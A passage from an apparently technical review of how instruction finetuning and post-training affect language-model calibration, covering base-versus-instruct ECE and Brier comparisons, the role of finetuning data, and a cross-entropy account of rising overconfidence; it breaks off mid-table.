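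Gemma 3 4B with the chat template is the clearest case. It was right 58.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.421 and a Brier score of 0.416. Suppose a model has the same accuracy and always gives 100% to one option. On top answers, its confidence is 1 and its accuracy 0.581, so its ECE is 0.419. Over all four options, a quarter of the probabilities are 1, with the same gap of 0.419. The other three quarters are 0, although those options are right 14% of the time. The ECE is then

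0.25 × 0.419 + 0.75 × 0.140 = 0.209

The published ECE is almost exactly the value for top answers. The Brier score is stronger evidence that the table does not average over all four options, because at this accuracy such an average cannot exceed about 0.35, whatever the probabilities, and the reported score is 0.416. The paper's appendix does not explain the discrepancy. The safest reading is that the table shows ECE for top answers, so its values shouldn't be compared with GPT-4's 0.074.

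On that reading, the Brier scores also show that some models' confidence, taken at face value, was hardly more useful than a constant 100%. A model that gives 100% to every top answer has a Brier score equal to its error rate. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B had an error rate of 0.419 and a Brier score of 0.416, and Gemma 3 27B had an error rate of 0.255 and a Brier score of 0.245. Llama 3.1 70B did better, with an error rate of 0.207 and a Brier score of 0.143. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a Brier score of 0.197 even though it got half the questions wrong.

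### Three pairs on three tests

Results on MMLU may not carry over to other tests. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and instruct versions of three models on MMLU, ARC-Easy (grade-school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They turned the likelihoods of the candidate answers into probabilities that add up to 1 and used the highest as the model's confidence. They then showed the model the question again with that answer and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer was correct.

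In the table, each cell gives the base model's value followed by the instruct model's.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE, answer probabilities | ECE, verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Qwen2.5 7B | 80.6% → 81.6% | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| ARC-Easy | Mistral 7B | 80.1% → 83.4% | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
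| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% → 82.5% | 0.016 → 0.127 | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | 57.4% → 69.2% | 0.051 → 0.152 | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8% → 75.9% | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

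ECE rose in all nine comparisons that used answer probabilities. On MMLU, the accuracy of Qwen and Mistral changed by only a tenth of a percentage point, but their ECE rose by 0.169 and 0.211. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen became both less accurate and worse calibrated, so overconfidence isn't simply a tradeoff for better accuracy.

ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, so Proskurina and colleagues also measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options have equal shares. It fell from base to instruct in every comparison. For Mistral on CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.736 to 0.268, so the instruct model concentrated its probability on far fewer options.

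ECE increased by an average of 0.145 on MMLU, 0.083 on CommonsenseQA and 0.022 on ARC-Easy. Llama's increase of 0.005 on ARC-Easy is too small to mean much. Conclusions based on MMLU alone may therefore overstate how much calibration worsens on easier questions.

Both recent studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, which allows a rough check of their results against each other. The base model's ECE was 0.066 in the first study and 0.005 in the second. After post-training, ECE rose by 0.051 in the first, with the plain prompt, and by 0.054 in the second. The increases are much closer than the starting values, although a single match could be a coincidence.

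### When the model states its confidence

The pattern is different for verbalised confidence, shown in the last column of the table. It rose in all nine comparisons, but its ECE fell in six of them. On ARC-Easy, for example, both versions of Llama were right 82.2% of the time. The base model stated an average confidence of 49.2%, 33 points too low, and the instruct model stated 90.4%, 8 points too high. ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085 because the instruct model was less overconfident than the base model had been underconfident.

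Qwen's stated confidence also rose, but from a lower starting point. On CommonsenseQA, it averaged 27.4% for the base model and 39.0% for the instruct model, which answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. The instruct model's stated confidence was still far below its accuracy, and its answer probabilities were less calibrated than the base model's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for verbalised percentages. With the plain prompt, the mean ECE across their six pairs rose from 0.393 for base models to 0.549 for instruct models. The most likely reason is that the two teams asked about different answers. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was usually right, so an underconfident model could improve by stating higher numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options. Three of the four are always wrong, so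 a model that becomes more confident about every option scores worse.

Neither result isolates the effect of post-training on verbalised confidence. A base model has had little training in rating an answer on request, and its ratings may depend more on how it interprets the prompt than on its confidence in the answer. Answer probabilities allow a fairer comparison of the two versions.

### Open-ended questions

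The recent results so far all concern multiple-choice questions, but people mostly use instruct models to get free-text answers. Nakkiran and colleagues covered that case in more than 650 evaluations. They tested 28 base models and their instruct versions, along with some instruct models that have no public base version. Most of the models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and most had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

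The questions came from GSM8K, the competition-level problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its makers chose because they were hard for GPT models. Each model answered in a single word or phrase and in a full sentence, and it also used chain-of-thought on the two mathematics sets. This gave ten settings per model, each with up to 10,000 questions. The researchers measured semantic confidence from 50 samples per question.

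Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident, unlike the base models that answered without chain-of-thought. So an instruct model often gives the same wrong answer in most of its 50 attempts, where the base model would spread them over several answers.

When models used chain-of-thought before answering, the base versions were underconfident on both GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. The instruct versions were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct but also underconfident on GSM8K, so post-training doesn't always produce overconfidence.

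Calibration errors for individual models were sometimes extreme. On OpenMathInstruct, the instruct model Qwen3 32B had errors of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.92 in its three answer styles, and Mistral Large had errors between 0.19 and 0.31. Instruct models were overconfident on this set, so an error of 0.92 means the model was almost certain of answers that were almost all wrong. The study didn't include a base version of either model, so these figures don't show how much calibration changed. On the mathematics questions, some models, especially Qwen's, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers discarded those longer replies, so the scores for single-word answers are based on a selected set of responses.

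These evaluations show that overconfidence after post-training isn't an artefact of answer letters, but they are less useful for measuring its exact size. The instruct models received formatting instructions and a chat template that the base models did not, so the prompts differ as well as the weights. The 650 results are also far from independent, because each model contributes up to ten of them and many models come from the same few families.

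Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations for each question from each model and measured how much the wording overlapped. The instruct model's explanations overlapped more than the base model's in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, this remained true when the researchers included only questions that both versions answered the same way and cut the explanations to equal lengths. But the increase in overlap didn't consistently go with the change in ECE, so it isn't a dependable sign of worse calibration.

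### What released models cannot show

Both recent multiple-choice studies attribute their results to "instruction tuning", which is broader than instruction finetuning as a single training stage. Comparing a base model with a released instruct model measures the combined effect of every stage of post-training. It can't show whether the instruction data harmed calibration, or whether supervised finetuning left calibration mostly intact and a later stage harmed it. Separating these effects requires intermediate versions of the same model, or controlled finetuning runs in which researchers choose the data.

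The spread between models is equally hard to interpret. Gemma 3 4B may have become so overconfident because of its data, its training method, the length of its training or its size. The developers changed all of these at once, and six pairs are too few to separate their effects statistically.

The base model is also an uncertain starting point, because developers may include questions and answers, or even instruction-style text, in its pretraining data. If so, some of the change in calibration may have happened before the first measurement, and the comparison would not include it.

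Most of these studies also don't establish what kind of calibration was lost. None of the three recent ones reports AUROC for its model pairs, so they don't show directly whether the instruct models still give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that is overconfident by 20 points can still rank its answers well, and its confidence would then still help in deciding which answers to check first.

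Outsiders can't make this comparison for the leading closed models, because the companies don't release base versions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could test whether GPT-5.2 is more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own, but they couldn't measure the effect of post-training without a base version. The companies could publish the comparison, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviews public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration results in any of them. The public before-and-after evidence on leading closed models is therefore largely one pair of plots from 2023, and the newer evidence comes from open models that are mostly much smaller.

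## Which properties of the finetuning data do the damage?

Finetuning data can be narrow because it repeats the same few tasks, covers one subject or language, or contains only information the model has already learned. Experiments in which researchers choose the finetuning data give some evidence on each of these. Lack of variety is a plausible cause of overconfidence, but nobody appears to have tested it in isolation. In the clearest experiment, models became more overconfident when they had already learned more of the information in their finetuning data.

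### Synthetic instructions and human conversations

Zhu and colleagues finetuned the same base model, LLaMA-7B, on two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains instruction-response pairs that an OpenAI model generated from only 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations between a user and an assistant, written by thousands of volunteers, of which they kept the roughly 11,000 that were in English and had a single exchange. They trained on each dataset for three epochs, or passes through the data, and used equal-sized samples so that quantity can't explain any difference between the two.

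The tests used ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages, and MMLU, as they had when tracking calibration during pretraining, but each prompt now began with an instruction, such as "Finish this sentence:".

When the researchers trained all of the model's weights, Alpaca harmed calibration the most and OpenAssistant harmed it less. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA had been before finetuning, perhaps because it had become better at following instructions. But ECE rose quickly in the later epochs. Accuracy was generally stable, so most of the change in ECE must have come from changes in confidence. Training on conversations therefore doesn't necessarily harm calibration on exam questions, at least at first.

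Zhu and colleagues suspect variety explains the difference. They turned the responses in both datasets into vectors that represent their meaning, then plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. OpenAssistant's responses were spread more evenly than Alpaca's, which formed dense clusters. This is to be expected, since many Alpaca pairs were derived from the same original task and are similar in format and content.

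The researchers call this explanation a presumption, based mostly on intuition. The plot is weak evidence because t-SNE can distort the size and density of clusters. They also did not vary diversity experimentally, and the datasets differ in more than diversity, since people wrote OpenAssistant and a model wrote nearly all of Alpaca. Model-written text is often more predictable, and training on predictable text could raise a model's confidence even if the topics were very diverse. With only two datasets, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

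### Who wrote the replies?

Another comparison seems to contradict the OpenAssistant result. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models with three related finetuned models: Alpaca (named after its dataset), Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The tests included sorting news articles by topic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers averaged the results over prompts with zero to eight solved examples.

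All three finetuned models were more accurate than their base models but less well calibrated. The difference was especially large for Vicuna, which was finetuned on conversations.

The two results may be compatible, because volunteers wrote the replies in OpenAssistant's conversations, while ChatGPT wrote those in Vicuna's. Developers usually compute the finetuning loss only on the assistant's replies, so Vicuna mostly learned to imitate another model, as Alpaca did. If this difference explains the results, who wrote the replies may matter more than whether the data are conversations or single instructions.

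This is only a hypothesis, because Zhang and colleagues compared released models, which differ in much more than who wrote the replies they were finetuned on. A proper test would be to finetune the same base model separately on human-written and model-written replies to the same prompts.

### Questions unlike the finetuning data

The theory of calibration from proper losses predicts miscalibration when the test questions don't resemble the training data. Such a mismatch is more likely with narrow data, because they resemble fewer questions.

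Earlier work had shown that pretraining can make a finetuned model better calibrated than one trained from scratch. *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models* (Mohta and Raffel, 2021) found that this benefit shrinks when the finetuning task comes from a different domain than the pretraining data. This suggests that finetuning on an unusual subject may lose some of the benefit. The shift they studied is between the pretraining and finetuning data, not between the finetuning and test data.

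Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the most useful figures on how the distance between the finetuning data and the test questions affects calibration, in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on about 4,500 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, then tested it on new OpenBookQA questions, two other sets of science questions, and four subject areas from MMLU.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
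|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 0.112 | 96.0% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 84.1% | 0.135 | 97.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.1% | 0.180 | 97.1% |
| MMLU business | 79.2% | 0.184 | 97.6% |
| MMLU culture | 79.5% | 0.176 | 97.1% |
| MMLU history | 77.6% | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| MMLU psychology | 73.5% | 0.234 | 96.9% |

ECE was about twice as high on the psychology test as on OpenBookQA. The last column, which is not in the paper, helps explain why. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the model's average confidence was between 96% and 98% on all seven tests. It was about as confident on psychology questions as on the science questions it had trained on, but it was wrong more often.

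The same calculation gives 98% to 99% for Qwen2.5 7B and 92% to 96% for Llama 2 13B. All three models therefore seem to have kept a similar level of confidence whatever the subject. One would expect this if narrow finetuning teaches a model a level of confidence that it then applies too widely. But the paper doesn't give the models' calibration on these tests before finetuning, so some of this uniform confidence may have been there already. All three were also instruct models before this training.

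Narrow finetuning can have a different effect when the test matches the training task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) finetuned six models on one task at a time and tested each model on the task it had trained on. There were three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), and solving math problems (GSM8K).

They used the prediction–rejection ratio instead of ECE, to measure how well confidence ranks answers by quality. Suppose we discard a model's answers one by one, starting with the least confident. The ratio is 1 if the remaining answers improve as fast as possible, and 0 if they improve no faster than if we discarded answers at random.

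Six models, three tasks and twelve confidence measures gave 216 comparisons. The ratio fell in 112 and rose in 104, and about 90 of the changes were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that finetuning can substantially change how useful confidence is, in an unpredictable direction.

However, the even split is probably an artefact. Two of the twelve measures are average token probability and average token entropy, which is high when a model is uncertain. Ranking answers by high probability or by low entropy should give nearly the same order, so the two measures should improve or worsen together. But in the published table, they changed in opposite directions, by similar amounts, for all 18 combinations of model and task. For BART, a small model, the changes on SQuAD were +0.626 and −0.638. Most likely, the calculation treated high entropy as high confidence, so the same change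 counted as an improvement on one measure and a worsening on the other.

For token probability alone, the ratio rose in 13 of the 18 combinations, including all six on SQuAD, but it fell for four of the six models on GSM8K. Narrow finetuning can therefore make a model better at ranking its answers on the task it was trained for. This doesn't rule out overconfidence, because the ratio depends only on the order of the confidences, not on how high they are.

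The experiments also provide some evidence that familiarity raises confidence. On SQuAD and GSM8K, models tended to be slightly more confident on test items that resembled something in the finetuning data. The relationship was weak but statistically significant.

### Languages missing from the finetuning data

Testing models in languages they weren't finetuned on is another way to check whether confidence spreads further than accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* finetuned three base models on instructions in widely used languages, then tested them in many others. The datasets included OpenHermes and the Tulu 3 mixture. The table shows average results across the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

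| Model | Finetuning data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None (base) | 32.6% | 0.051 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.317 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 35.9% | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | None (base) | 35.4% | 0.041 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.053 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 39.1% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base) | 43.1% | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 43.9% | 0.071 |
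| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 44.0% | 0.073 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all six finetuning runs, while average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points. Calibration worsened most clearly in Yoruba, where the models became more confident but their accuracy didn't change. The paper describes Yoruba as absent from the finetuning data.

These runs are more informative than comparisons of released models because they include only supervised finetuning. They show that instruction finetuning can raise ECE without preference training.

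Results were less consistent on a second test, MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. Average accuracy rose in every run, by 3.7 to 11.6 points. ECE rose for Gemma and Llama but fell for Mistral, from 0.150 to 0.132 after finetuning on OpenHermes and to 0.129 after Tulu 3.

It is also unclear whether the missing languages caused the overconfidence. Calibration on GlobalMMLU worsened in English too, even though English was well represented in the finetuning data. To isolate the effect of language coverage, researchers would have to compare these runs with runs finetuned on similar instructions in many languages.

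Zhu and colleagues' comparison of Alpaca and OpenAssistant may not generalise to other models. In the table, OpenHermes harmed Gemma's calibration far more than Tulu 3 did, but Tulu 3 was slightly worse for Mistral and Llama.

### Has anyone varied diversity directly?

Ideally, researchers would draw several samples from a large pool of instructions that differ in diversity but not in size, authorship or difficulty. They would then finetune the same base model on each sample and compare calibration. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published this exact experiment, but a few published experiments come close.

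The closest test of whether diverse finetuning data helps is an experiment in which Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its own success on four tasks instead of one. But they tested it on the same kinds of tasks they had added, so its better predictions may have come from familiarity with those tasks rather than from diversity itself.

Zhang and colleagues varied the diversity of the prompt by asking LLaMA-7B to classify film reviews after showing it either several different solved examples or one example repeated several times. With eight examples, ECE was 0.064 and accuracy 95.4% when the examples differed, compared with 0.111 and 82.0% when one was repeated. Variety clearly helped, but the model's weights never changed. Repetition also lowered accuracy sharply, whereas finetuning usually leaves accuracy steady or raises it while confidence rises faster.

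Adding more examples of the same kind may not help much. *Confident in a Confidence Score* finetuned models on 100 to 2,000 examples of a single task. When the number of epochs was fixed, larger samples also meant more training steps, and sample size made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 comparisons. When training was fixed at 2,500 steps, sample size made a significant difference in only 13. This suggests that part of the apparent effect of dataset size comes from longer training. These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of diversity, since the larger samples still covered only one task.

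The pretraining data may matter too. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that the relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy is established in pretraining and largely survives supervised finetuning. Compared with pretraining on general web text, pretraining on web text filtered for educational content sometimes weakened this relationship while preserving or improving accuracy, but the effect depended strongly on model size.

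They recommend choosing pretraining data carefully rather than correcting calibration afterwards. Their evidence is limited because they measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which wouldn't change if finetuning added 20 points to every confidence score.

Whether a finetuned model's writing becomes more or less diverse depends on how one measures diversity. Proskurina and colleagues found that Mistral's explanations on CommonsenseQA overlapped more after post-training, yet the share of distinct word pairs in them rose.

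### Facts the model already knows

Wang and colleagues directly varied how much of the finetuning data the model already knew. They sorted questions using a method from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which classifies each fact by how often a model answers correctly when asked the question many times. The categories range from facts the model reliably gets right to facts it never gets right. Wang and colleagues simplified them to known and unknown.

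One study built six finetuning sets of equal size from OpenBookQA. The proportion of known questions increased from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last, in steps of 20 percentage points, and the remaining questions were unknown. The study finetuned Llama 3 8B on each set and tested it on OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MathQA, a set of mathematics questions.

Calibration generally worsened as the share of known questions grew, on OpenBookQA and the two other tests. Even replacing the first fifth made it worse. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. The researchers found the same effect on calibration with three other models, with other finetuning sets, including open-ended medical questions, and when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

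During finetuning on known questions only, accuracy on the OpenBookQA test levelled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising, so a gap opened between them. During finetuning on unknown questions only, accuracy and confidence rose together, so the gap stayed small.

Finetuning on known questions raised the model's overall confidence and also made that confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. By step 600, the model trained on them had an average confidence above 85% both when it was right and when it was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

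This experiment is the strongest evidence that a specific property of finetuning data causes overconfidence, because the researchers varied that property in steps and kept dataset size fixed. It also complicates the idea that narrow data cause it, since a dataset can cover a thousand subjects and still contain almost nothing new to the model. Some of the difference between Alpaca and OpenAssistant might come from how much of each dataset LLaMA had already learned, which Zhu and colleagues didn't measure.

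However, the harm could come from the known questions themselves or from having too few unknown ones. All six sets were the same size, so adding known questions meant removing unknown ones. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues deleted known questions without replacing them. Deleting 25% improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, although accuracy improved as they deleted more. Known questions therefore aren't harmful in every dataset, and developers can't fix calibration just by deleting them. Wang and colleagues instead propose CogCalib, a training method that treats known and unknown questions differently.

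Difficulty is another possible explanation. The unknown questions are, by definition, ones the model gets wrong, so they are probably harder on average. A model may take longer to become confident on hard questions whether or not they contain new facts. The experiment also started from instruct models, so the effect may be different in a base model learning to follow instructions for the first time.

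### New facts and hallucination

The advice to include new facts seems to conflict with research on hallucination, where a model states falsehoods. Gekhman and colleagues, whose method Wang and colleagues borrowed, found that models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones, but hallucinate more as they learn the unknown ones.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates their experiment and interprets the effect as forgetting. The finetuning data mix facts the model knows very well with facts it doesn't know, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book. Accuracy on the known training facts shows whether the model has learned the format, and accuracy on the unknown ones shows whether it has learned anything new. Accuracy on facts the model knew before finetuning but didn't see during it shows how much it has forgotten. The facts are largely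 unrelated, so learning one shouldn't help with the rest.

Finetuning on new facts could increase hallucination and still improve calibration, because hallucination is about how often the model is wrong, while calibration also depends on how confident it is. Suppose a model finetuned on known facts gets 80 of 100 questions right with an average confidence of 95%, and another finetuned on new facts gets 70 right with an average confidence of 72%. The second model makes 30 errors instead of 20, but its average confidence is only 2 points too high instead of 15.

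The experiments also tested different things. Wang and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, where a model can't invent an answer, and measured overall performance on the task. The hallucination experiments tested whether models could still recall specific facts from pretraining. Training length may also matter, since hallucination increases only as the model learns the new facts. Wang and colleagues might have found a less favourable result if they had trained longer on unknown questions.

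Finetuning on new facts may also cause overconfidence. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models learned new facts and then gave the newly learned answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that a novel is in Finnish might become more likely to answer "Finnish" when asked about the language of other books. If those answers are wrong, the model has become more confident in its errors.

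The conflict matters in practice because some developers may deliberately limit finetuning to what the model already knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) tested several ways of doing this with Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. The method that reduced factual errors the most rewrites each training response to keep only the claims that the base model can consistently recall. It also largely preserved the models' other abilities and made them better at declining questions they couldn't answer.

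In Wang and colleagues' experiment, finetuning only on known material gave the worst calibration. The same might not happen with Becker and colleagues' method, because they worked with longer responses and removed individual claims instead of whole questions. Better refusals could even improve calibration if the model declines questions it would have answered overconfidently. Developers who use this method to reduce hallucination should measure calibration separately, since a model can make fewer false statements and still be poorly calibrated.

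## How does finetuning raise confidence faster than accuracy?

When Wang and colleagues finetuned a model on questions it could already answer, its accuracy soon levelled off while its confidence kept rising. The best-supported explanation is that finetuning data usually contain one answer per prompt, so cross-entropy rewards the model for moving that answer's probability towards 100%. The loss also doesn't distinguish between learning how to phrase a reply and becoming more certain of its content, so teaching a model a format can make it overconfident in its answers. Some researchers add that finetuning makes a model's internal features less varied, but their theorem is too weak to support this, and a recent measurement suggests the opposite.

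### One answer per prompt

The slope of the cross-entropy loss shows why confidence keeps rising after the model's top answer is already right. If y is the correct next token and z(y) is its logit, the loss is

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(j))

The first term has a slope of −1 with respect to z(y). The slope of the second is exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(j)), which is p(y) itself. Together they give

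∂L/∂z(y) = p(y) − 1

For any other token k, the slope is p(k). Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, so it raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p(y) and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. The upward push, 1 − p(y), falls from 0.39 when the correct token's probability is 61% to 0.05 at 95%, and reaches zero only at 100%. It doesn't depend on whether the correct token is already the top choice.

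In the earlier four-option question, the logits are 2, 1, 0 and 0. If A is correct, changing the logits directly by these amounts raises A's probability from 61% to 73%, 80% and then 84% over three steps. A was the top answer from the start, so accuracy doesn't change. Real training adjusts weights instead of logits, but the push on each logit is the same.

When the answers vary, the same slope leads to the true frequency, as expected of a proper loss. If a context in the training text is followed by A 70% of the time and by B 30% of the time, the average slope on A's logit is

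0.7 × (p − 1) + 0.3 × p = p − 0.7

When 70% of the training responses to a question give the same answer, training pushes the model's probability for that answer toward 70%. But a finetuning dataset usually has only one response per prompt, and training for three epochs shows the model that same response three times. Each time, the slope of the loss with respect to the answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the model's probability for the answer. The loss is therefore lowest when p is 100%, even if a hundred experts would have split 70 to 30 on the question.

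This alone would only make the model overconfident on prompts it has memorised. Its confidence can spread to new questions because it uses the same weights for all of them. As a simplified picture, suppose that training can only multiply all the logits by a factor s. Consider two-option questions on which the logits differ by g and the top option is right a share a of the time. If p is the model's confidence in the top option, the average loss has the slope

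dL/ds = g × (p − a)

Training therefore increases s until confidence matches accuracy on the finetuning questions. If the model has memorized those answers, a is 1 and s keeps growing. A larger s also raises confidence on new questions, where a may be only 0.7, and nothing in the finetuning data corrects this overconfidence. The top answers stay the same, so accuracy does not improve. This also fits the result for known questions, where a is close to 1 from the start.

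*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data. The study finetuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the ImageNet photo collection. On new ImageNet photos, accuracy rose from 68% to 82% and ECE from 0.057 to 0.088. On five collections of less familiar images, such as sketches, average accuracy barely changed (58.4% to 57.5%), but average ECE nearly tripled, from 0.074 to 0.219.

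### When one answer per prompt does no harm

The formula for s also implies that finetuning can improve calibration if the model is about as accurate on the finetuning questions as on the test questions. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that finetuning normally should improve calibration. Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, a model finetuned on data that represent a task well should be calibrated on that task.

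Researchers finetuned the instruct version of Qwen3 4B on training data for seven tasks, including news classification, commonsense questions, mathematics and trivia. On these tasks, average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so the model's confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

This limits the argument from single answers but doesn't refute it. The tests covered the same tasks as the finetuning data, and the starting model was already badly overconfident, so it had plenty of room to improve. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers measured confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was correct, and they had also finetuned it on such judgements. Those judgements probably included both "yes" and "no" for similar answers, which would make them more like the context with a 70–30 split than a prompt with one fixed answer.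 One answer per prompt therefore causes overconfidence mainly when the model fits its finetuning answers much better than it answers the test questions.

### Does confidence rise during finetuning?

*Confident in a Confidence Score* followed this process epoch by epoch, training each of six models on translation, SQuAD or GSM8K for ten epochs. It measured confidence as the average log probability of an answer's tokens, and the distribution of these values shifted upwards during training.

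The paper concludes that finetuning raises confidence on most outputs, regardless of how their quality changes. From one epoch to the next, confidence rose for 51% to 68% of test items, often a slim majority, depending on the model and task. On SQuAD and GSM8K, quality did not improve in most of these cases. For BART on SQuAD, for example, confidence rose in 55% of cases, but quality rose with it in only 9.5%.

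The scoring partly explains this gap, because an answer that was already right can't improve and so counts as no gain in quality. Translation is scored on a finer scale, and for five of the six models, translation quality improved in more than half of the cases where confidence rose.

Comparing the first epoch with the finished model also suggests that finetuning pushes confidence up. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, more items gained confidence while losing quality than the reverse. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, where 51% of items gained confidence while losing quality and 12% did the reverse. But Google's Flan-T5 showed the opposite pattern on all three tasks.

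In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After finetuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

The paper also reports that finetuning made measures of agreement between samples underconfident, but this finding is doubtful. It rests on the variance between answers sampled while parts of the network are randomly switched off, and higher variance means less agreement. In nearly every combination, the results for this measure moved in the opposite direction to those for token probability, as the results for entropy did. The calculation most likely treated high uncertainty as high confidence again.

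### Looking for the change inside the model

If finetuning works partly like multiplying all the logits by the same number, researchers might be able to find the part of the network that does this. Entropy neurons are a natural candidate because these units in the last layer make the probabilities flatter or sharper while barely affecting their order.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model and compared base models with their post-trained versions. Most of the neurons were the same in both and had very similar weights, so changes to these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. A multiplier is still possible, because earlier layers could activate the same neurons more or less strongly, or the change could be spread across the network.

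The study also suggests that post-training preserves much of the information in a model's internal states about whether a statement is true. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using the internal states of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Applied to the instruct model's internal states, it classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for a classifier trained on the instruct model itself. Across six sets of statements, the two classifiers' accuracy never differed by more than 4 percentage points, and the results were similar for a version with only supervised finetuning. A model can therefore become overconfident in its output even though a classifier can still separate true statements from false ones using its internal states.

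### Confusing the format with the answer

A finetuned model has to learn how to reply as well as what to reply. He and colleagues argue that finetuning makes models overconfident because it trains both at once. Their formula for option letters, which helps explain why base models may need examples, also holds for any reply y to a prompt x:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, F) × p(F | x)

F is the format of the reply, such as starting with an option letter or with an explanation. The factor p(F | x) describes the model's uncertainty about the format, and p(y | x, F) describes its uncertainty about the answer once the format is settled. The formula follows from summing over all possible formats. If every reply has exactly one format, the terms for all the other formats are zero.

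Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss has two parts:

−log p(y | x) = −log p(y | x, F) − log p(F | x)

In the earlier example, a base model starts with a letter 20% of the time and then picks B with a well-calibrated probability of 70%. If B is correct, the loss on "B" is 1.61 + 0.36 = 1.97, where the 1.61 comes from the format and the 0.36 from the choice of letter. Training could remove the 1.61 and leave the 70% unchanged, which is roughly what solved examples in the prompt do for a base model. But cross-entropy is the sum of both parts, so training also reduces the 0.36, which it can do only by moving the 70% towards 100%.

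He and colleagues found that supervised finetuning raised the average confidence of two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on MMLU, whether or not their accuracy or their tendency to begin with a bracketed letter also rose.

### The duplicate-question experiment

To separate the two effects, He and colleagues finetuned Llama 13B on the narrow task of classifying pairs of questions from the website Quora as duplicates or not. One example pair was "How could I fix my sleep schedule?" and "How can I change my sleep schedule?" The model answered with an opening bracket and a letter, A for not duplicate or B for duplicate.

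The bracket carries only the format, and the letter carries only the answer. This allowed the researchers to train three versions on the same data, changing only which tokens counted towards the loss:

| Version | Tokens in the loss | Result on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
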